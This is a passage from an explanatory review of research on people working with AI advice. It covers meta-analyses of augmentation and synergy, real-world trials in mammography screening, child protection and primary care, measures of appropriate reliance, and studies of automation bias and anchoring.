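Results also depend on the type of task. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did worse than the better of people or AI alone on decision tasks, by 0.27, and better on creation tasks, by 0.19. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, as only 34 effect sizes came from those tasks. In the 2026 data, AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, and the two were more evenly matched in creation tasks.

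Creation tasks may also be easier to divide between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a report and let the AI write the routine parts. In a typical decision experiment, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer, and the person then chooses between them. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to show an effect. The 2026 meta-analysis, which had more experiments, linked dividing the work to both augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031).

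The two differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found so little effect that they suggested researchers might give the subject less attention. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (*p* = 0.002). This may be because language models give more useful explanations than older systems did. But an explanation that only made people more willing to accept advice would also increase augmentation whenever the AI was better than the person, without helping anyone spot its mistakes.

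These comparisons are exploratory. The team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and a result as strong as *p* = 0.031 occurs by chance about once in 32 tests. The features also overlap. For instance, experiments that divide the work may also use different tasks and more skilled participants. Only an experiment that varies nothing but the division of labour could show that dividing the work causes the improvement.

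### Two services that improved

The best evidence from a real service comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. For half of the women, chosen at random, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Sweden. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

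According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. A difference this size could easily be chance. But the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

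Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. But sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening might have caught many of the others, in which case the benefit depends on how much earlier treatment helps. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is cited in the position paper as a sign of real benefit.

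The other service, studied in *Better Together?*, is child protection in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The team saw no score for the other households. The score relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard.

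The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers used hospital records to measure harm, because many cases of abuse and neglect never reach the agency. When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, since the children they didn't investigate came to less harm than those not investigated by teams without it. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

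State law requires some investigations whatever the score, so the researchers could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Instead, they modelled one in which the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Some children whom the workers visited would not have been investigated under the algorithm, and nobody knows what would have happened to them. The researchers assumed that these children would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. Even so, if a visit has a realistic effect, the real teams with the score did slightly better than the modelled algorithm. The difference was not statistically significant, so synergy is plausible but unproven. In Dane County, by contrast, judges who saw a risk score did not clearly make better decisions.

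### Advice that changed little

Language models have had less success so far in helping doctors and patients reach decisions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care because there are too few doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an AI assistant with their electronic records and 51 to use the same records without it. As an officer typed up a consultation, GPT-4o read the notes, showed a green, yellow or red signal and offered advice.

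The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement.

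The officers' notes did improve. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 of them and found that officers with AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not necessarily mean better care. The reviewers also looked at 1,000 cases in which the AI had shown a red signal. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, and a newer one might give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

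A smaller trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, also tested the AI alone, which the Kenyan trial did not. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of them could use a language model as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who consulted it would have scored much higher by submitting its answers instead.

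People with less training may gain more from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The model helped the students a great deal, but without a result for the model alone, we cannot tell whether the students improved on its answers.

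People without medical training also ask chatbots for medical advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed 600 adults in Germany a description of symptoms written by a real patient. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treatment at home. They were then randomly assigned to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

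Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who used Ada but barely changed among those who used ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%). The trial had no group that reconsidered without advice, but the ChatGPT result suggests that reconsidering does little by itself to improve accuracy. Ada had earlier got 19 of the same 27 cases right, or about 70%, so the people who used it improved but were still less accurate than the app alone.

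It is a little surprising that participants did no better with ChatGPT. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, reports accuracy of 58% to 76% for language models and 47% to 62% for lay people on this kind of question. If ChatGPT did that well on these cases, the participants made poor use of it. They also read a prepared answer and could not ask questions, so the trial is weak evidence about real conversations.

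In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested live conversations between a chatbot and 2,113 people in China. Half of the people first took a short online course on using the chatbot, and they understood their health needs better than the rest, scoring 2.95 compared with 2.34. But everyone in the trial used the chatbot, because the shortage of doctors made it impractical to include a group receiving ordinary care. The trial therefore shows that training helps people use a chatbot, but not whether they are better off with one than without.

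### Why a service can improve without synergy

A service usually compares its staff with and without the AI, which tests for augmentation. A laboratory can also test for synergy. A system can show augmentation without synergy, as happened with the hotel reviews. MASAI had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists and the AI achieved synergy.

A service can also benefit in ways that a test of accuracy would miss. If radiologists found as many cancers with 44% less reading, a laboratory study that measured only accuracy would show no effect, but a screening programme short of radiologists would be much better off. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with 2,069 patients, those who spoke to a chatbot before seeing a specialist had consultations 28.7% shorter than those who did not. Patients also found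 it easier to communicate with the specialist, and neither result depends on better diagnoses.

The two successful services also divided the work between the AI and people, which is rare in laboratory experiments. In most experiments, the AI answers every case and a person decides whether to accept its answer. In Sweden, the AI also determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so radiologists spent their time where it was most likely to matter. In Colorado, the score summarised the family's history, and social workers assessed the new allegation. The 2026 meta-analysis also linked divided work to better results, but two services are too few to confirm the link.

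Finally, researchers can test for synergy only on tasks that the AI can do entirely alone. This excludes a lot of real work, such as deciding whether to visit a family when the algorithm has no data from the latest report. The synergy results therefore come from the kind of task where people are easiest to replace.

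## How can one tell whether people rely on the AI in the right cases?

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers make a difference often starts with how often they override the AI, since it already has that figure. Suppose they accept 98% of the AI's outputs. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewers reject exactly the other 2%, every final decision is right. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, at least 28 of every 100 final decisions are wrong. A reviewer who approved nearly everything unread would also accept about 98%. To distinguish these situations, one has to know which outputs the reviewers accepted and whether those outputs were right.

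### What an override rate leaves open

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how much the accuracy of final decisions can vary when the override rate stays the same. They consider decisions with two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives a right decision. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and the reviewer accepts seven and rejects three, an override rate of 30%. If the reviewer accepts the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the reviewer instead rejects three right recommendations and accepts all three wrong ones, only four final decisions are right.

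Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of outputs that people accept. If *A* is at least as large as *p*, and the AI does better than a coin toss, final accuracy lies somewhere between

*A* + *p* − 1 and 1 + *p* − *A*.

If people accept 98% of an AI's recommendations, their final decisions will be right 96% to 100% of the time when the AI is right 98% of the time, and 68% to 72% of the time when it is right 70% of the time. Final accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the AI, and you can't tell from the override rate how accurate the AI is.

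Reviewers who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones have an expected accuracy of *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*), where *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the share of its outputs they accept. This is never higher than the AI's own accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and they accept 70% of its outputs, they would get 58% right. Each extra override lowers their expected accuracy, so simply telling these reviewers to override more often would do harm. We should also expect a low override rate from good reviewers of an excellent AI. To beat an AI that is right 90% of the time, reviewers must accept more than 80% of its outputs, and to beat one that is right 98% of the time, they must accept more than 96%.

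Changes in the acceptance rate are just as hard to interpret. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of an AI's recommendations at random and get half of their decisions right. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations and reject every wrong one. Another leads them to accept 90% and reject only correct ones. Both raise their accuracy to 60%, in the second case because they reject so few recommendations.

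A person can also agree with an AI without relying on it. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decision usually matched the risk score's recommendation even when the judge had not seen the score.

### Trust is not reliance

Another common approach is to ask people whether they trust the AI. But trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help you when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose, while reliance here means acting on the system's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. Someone may also trust an adviser in general but reject particular advice.

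People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only roughly match how often they follow it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425). Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI.

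Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI in the right cases, and even a perfect measure of reliance would not show whether people do this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Eight of these also reported an agreement fraction, and eight reported a switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The switch fraction excludes coincidental agreement, but neither fraction takes into account who was right. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would score 100% however often the AI was wrong.

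### The eight reliance patterns

A more informative record has three entries for each case: whether the person's first judgment was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. Each entry is 1 for right or 0 for wrong, which gives eight possible reliance patterns. For example, 011 means the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the final decision was right.

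Campagner and colleagues counted these patterns in seven datasets from experiments with clinicians. The clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one experiment, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from video clips with a real AI tool.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
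|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrong, rejects right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person wrong, accepts right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person right, accepts wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person right, rejects wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, decision right | 947 | 6,464 |

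People can agree with an AI often without relying on it much. In the knee study, the radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's answer 71% of the time, but most of that agreement existed before they saw its answer. They disagreed with the AI 507 times at first and switched to its answer in only 67 of those cases.

Researchers disagree about which patterns to count. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a wrong final decision is overreliance if the advice was wrong and underreliance if the advice was right, regardless of the person's first judgment. By this method, the radiologists over-relied in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong (000 and 100) and under-relied in 20% of those where it was right (010 and 110), so overreliance looks like the bigger problem.

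Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four patterns in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. If a radiologist misreads a scan and the AI then gives the same wrong answer, the AI has not caused the radiologist to give up a correct judgment. In the remaining cases, the radiologists accepted wrong advice 9% of the time when they had first been right, and rejected right advice 84% of the time when they had first been wrong. The same data now show underreliance to be a much bigger problem than overreliance.

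Each method is useful for a different purpose. A hospital that hopes its radiologists will catch the AI's errors should care that they missed 103 of 306, even if they would have made most of those errors without the AI. But someone who wants to know how the AI's advice changes people's minds should use only the cases where it could have changed them.

### Two rates, read together

Schemmer and colleagues recommend two rates, calculated from the four remaining patterns. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgments that people correct when the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgments that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong.

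relative AI reliance = 011 / (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance = 101 / (101 + 100)

For the knee study, these are 46/284 = 16% and 202/223 = 91%. For colorectal endoscopy, they are 827/1,078 = 77% and 954/1,494 = 64%. The radiologists nearly always kept their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but meant they rejected most of the good advice. The endoscopists changed their minds much more often.

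Both rates are needed, because someone who ignored the AI completely would score 0% on accepting right advice and 100% on rejecting wrong advice, and someone who always followed it would score the reverse. The gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice shows whether they can tell the two apart. If they accepted advice at random, there would be no gap. The radiologists accepted 16% of right advice and 9% of wrong advice, a gap of seven percentage points. The endoscopists accepted 77% and 36%, a gap of 41 points.

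This comparison matters in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. People therefore accepted 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart and mostly kept their own answers. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, people accepted 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, a larger but still small gap.

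Researchers who use signal detection theory, which originally described how well people pick out a faint signal from noise, separate the same two things. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes good advice from bad, and response bias is their general readiness to accept advice of any quality. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines them in a formula for final accuracy. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *p* the AI's accuracy, *G* the share of good advice that the person accepts after being wrong, and *B* the share of bad advice that the person accepts after being right. If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, then

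final accuracy = *hp* + *h*(1 − *p*)(1 − *B*) + (1 − *h*)*pG*.

A person who is right 70% of the time might work with an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the person accepts 60% of good advice and 20% of bad advice, final accuracy is 84.8%. If the person becomes less critical and accepts 85% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, accuracy rises to 89.5%. It rises because the AI is usually right, even though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. With a weak AI, the same change could lower accuracy.

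A single combined score can hide a change of this kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that a new interface design can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement will miss this.

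### When the corrections add up to synergy

The patterns also show what it takes for people with AI to do better than either alone. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. The final decision can then be better than the AI's only when a person rejects wrong advice (101), and worse only when a person rejects right advice (010). It can be better than the person's first judgment only through accepted right advice (011), and worse only through accepted wrong advice (100). Synergy therefore requires

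Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Synergy requires that people correct the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it, and that the AI correct people more often than it misleads them. Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient under the assumption about agreement. The proof is essentially a tally of right and wrong decisions, so the conditions cannot predict whether a new system will achieve synergy. If it doesn't, they show afterwards which kind of mistake prevented it.

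Clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer on which they and the AI agreed. Allowing for this adds 001 to the left side of each inequality and 110 to the right. In the knee study, the radiologists corrected the AI's answer 203 times and changed it from right to wrong 249 times, so they made 46 fewer right decisions than the AI alone.

Here are the results for all seven datasets, calculated from the pattern counts. The last three achieved synergy.

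| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right advice rejected (010) | Wrong advice accepted (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 649 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 350 | 61 |
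| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 345 | 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 9 | 5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 251 | 540 |

Synergy appeared only where people were at least slightly better than the AI, which fits the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. People did not have to handle both right and wrong advice well for it to appear. In the colitis study, clinicians whose first answer was wrong rejected right advice about twice as often as they accepted it, but clinicians overall started out more accurate than the AI and kept most of their right answers.

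Two of the three successes are weaker evidence than they appear. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. In the colitis study, clinicians got 70 more decisions right out of 4,336 with the AI than alone. More than half of that net gain came from cases where the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was also wrong, and the clinician then found the right answer. Clinicians might have made some of these corrections without the AI, just by looking at the case again.

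### Did a strong AI stop clinicians from correcting it?

In all four failures, cases where clinicians rejected the AI's right advice outnumbered cases where they accepted its wrong advice, by between about six to one and 11 to one. The clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. If they had deferred too much, they would often have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. The counts are therefore evidence against Campagner and colleagues' interpretation of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors.

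If these clinicians had never given up a right answer for a wrong one, they would still have done worse than the AI alone in the knee, heart and bleeding studies. In the knee study, the radiologists made 46 fewer right decisions than the AI, and keeping their right answers would have added only 21. This change would have been enough only in the small-bowel study, where the clinicians were 21 short. Accepting more right advice could have produced synergy in all four studies. In the knee study, the radiologists would have needed to accept 47 of the 238 pieces of right advice they rejected.

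A stronger AI makes synergy harder even if people work just as carefully, because it leaves them fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule it wrongly. In the knee study, only the radiologist was right at first in 223 cases, and only the AI was right in 284.

These results don't rule out that strong AI sometimes discourages people from correcting it, because the seven datasets cover different tasks and the AI was simulated in five of them, including all four failures. A direct test would give similar clinicians the same cases, randomly assign them a stronger or weaker AI, and check whether those with the stronger AI gave up more of their right answers.

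### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

All of these rates are based on how things turned out, so a doctor who sensibly follows a very accurate AI counts as over-relying whenever the AI is wrong. The rates also give all mistakes equal weight, whether the AI was much more likely than the person to be right or only slightly more likely.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the human's first judgment and the AI's recommendation, and follows the judgment or the recommendation, whichever is more likely to be right. The paper defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. Overreliance means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underreliance means following it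 less often. Both terms describe someone's overall behaviour, not single decisions.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right on 48 of the 60 sharp scans, and the doctor is right on 30 of the 40 blurred ones.

- Always following the AI gives 58 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 42. The better of these, 58, is the baseline.
- Following the AI on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones gives 78, which is the benchmark. The most that combining them could add is therefore 20.
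- The real doctor follows the AI on 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, chosen at random within each kind, and can expect to get 62 right.

The doctor followed the AI 70 times, and the ideal decision-maker would have followed it 60 times. Someone who follows the AI 70 times can get at most 73 answers right, by accepting its answer on all the sharp scans and ten of the blurred ones. So of the 16 answers the doctor lost compared with the ideal decision-maker, only five were lost by following the AI too often, and the other 11 by following it on the wrong scans.

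Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. If *R* is the benchmark, *R*₀ the baseline, *Rᵐ* the best possible result at the person's actual reliance level, and *B* the person's actual result, then

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

In the example, they are 25% and 55%. The doctor achieved the remaining 20% of the possible gain.

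The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved their results, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved little, because they needed information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

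In another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using their judgments. A researcher who knew this beforehand would have chosen a different task to study synergy.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike, as with written reviews. If researchers calculate it directly from the results, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answers in advance, which makes real people look worse than they should. Grouping similar cases gives a more cautious estimate. Guo and colleagues used the direct method for their main results and say that grouping led to the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not cover someone who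 estimates a house at £300,000, sees the AI's estimate of £400,000 and settles on £350,000. A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), estimates how much useful information the person and the AI each have that the other does not use.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | A first judgment made without the AI | The right answer |
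|---|---|---|
| Agreement or override rate | No | No |
| Switch fraction | Yes | No |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected | No | Yes |
| Schemmer and colleagues' two rates | Yes | Yes |
| Campagner and colleagues' two conditions for synergy | Yes | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues' two losses | Yes | Yes, and details of each case |

Most workplaces have only the information needed for the first row. Researchers can ask people for a judgment before showing them the AI's output, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But many real jobs have no such step, because the AI's output is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the file. Adding the step can also change how people behave. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first answer. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest,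 they found that people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Rates measured this way may therefore not apply where reviewers see the AI's output from the start.

An organisation that lacks people's first judgments can still learn something if it knows the right answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show how to calculate how many overrides were right and how many were wrong from the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy and the acceptance rate. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people accept 90% of its outputs, and 60% of final decisions are right, then every override must have been a mistake.

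The right answer is often harder to get than the first judgment. A hospital may learn it from a later biopsy, but in bail cases the selective labels problem can make it impossible to learn. Text from generative AI adds another problem, which Raees and Papangelis say researchers have hardly studied. If a caseworker keeps half of an AI-drafted letter and rewrites the rest, there may be no single right version to compare it with, and neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes what the caseworker did.

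## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Relative self-reliance can show how often people give up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, but not why. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the early 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. Their main explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

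Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong prompt, as when software marks a harmless shadow on a scan and the radiologist calls the patient back. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist overlooks it.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count a mistake as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but has only received bad information if there is no contrary evidence. They call the bias weak if the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong if the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form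 to negligence and the strong form to deferring to an authority.

### Cockpits and simulators

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had pilots deal with an engine fire in a simulator. Some used an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other instruments contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots followed the advice, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist who made the same mistake.

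Mosier and colleagues (1998) defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In their study, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared.

People miss problems without automation too, so a missed problem does not by itself show that an automated aid was to blame. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these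 events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and one followed none.

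The aid still helped students on balance. On the 88 events where it worked, students with the aid responded correctly 83 times, compared with 72 for students without it. That gain of 11 correct responses outweighed a loss of about six on the 12 events where the aid failed. Automation bias can therefore be common even among people whose decisions have improved overall.

### Where the attention goes

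It is puzzling that people sometimes follow an aid when it contradicts a gauge they know to be accurate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, offers an influential explanation based mainly on attention.

On this account, people have little reason to check an aid that is nearly always right. If they also have work to do by hand, such as following a target, that work competes with checking for their attention, and they look less often at the information behind the aid's output. Nothing usually goes wrong when they skip a check, so they skip more. When the aid does fail, they may not look at the gauge that would reveal the failure, or they may look at it without taking in what it shows, much as people glance at a watch and a moment later cannot tell you the time.

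A reviewer can open the file, and even look at the right line, without noticing the error. Auditors of human review therefore can't treat access logs or eye-tracking data as proof that the reviewer noticed it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. The bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps people analyse the situation.

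Some evidence fits this account less well. If Skitka's students had shifted their attention from the gauges to the target, they should have followed the target better than the students without an aid, but the two groups did not differ significantly. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even where people had only one task, such as reading heart traces, so competing work is not essential. People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

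A rival explanation is that people trust machines too much. This does not fit Skitka's students well, because they followed the aid even though they underrated it. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A later study by Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between following wrong instructions and believing that computers make better decisions. The link had been strong in earlier work, where all the relevant information was in view. Inattention may therefore explain more of the errors when people have to look for the evidence, while trust may explain more when the evidence is already in front of them.

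### Anchoring

People can also be influenced by a machine without accepting its answer. Anchoring is the tendency for a piece of information, often the first one a person receives, to pull their estimate towards it. Researchers measure the pull of advice by how far someone moves from an initial estimate *I* towards the advice *A* before settling on a final estimate *F*:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

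Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. If a genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, that shift is enough to change the decision from rejecting the sample to accepting it.

Expertise does not prevent anchoring. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which the roll of loaded dice affected the sentences German legal professionals chose. In another, estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices, which swayed them as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property's features. A reviewer's sincere statement that the AI had no influence is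 therefore weak evidence.

Any shift towards the dice was a mistake because they contained no information about the right sentence, but an AI's estimate does, so moving towards it is often sensible. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best guess is halfway between them. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Evidence that anchoring on an AI is harmful would have to show that people move too far, or that they move as far when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

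### Tumour cells under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts for automation bias and anchoring. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The predictions, including the mistakes, came from a real AI. It was accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others, partly because most of them came from collections other than the one it was trained on.

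With the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 14 without it. To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold for a genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgments, or 7%, an expert who had been right the first time ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong ended up on the right side along with the AI. On this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell.

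The 7% is a share of all the judgments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share must be higher among those in which the AI was wrong. But some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second look even without AI, and we don't know how many because no group repeated the task unaided.

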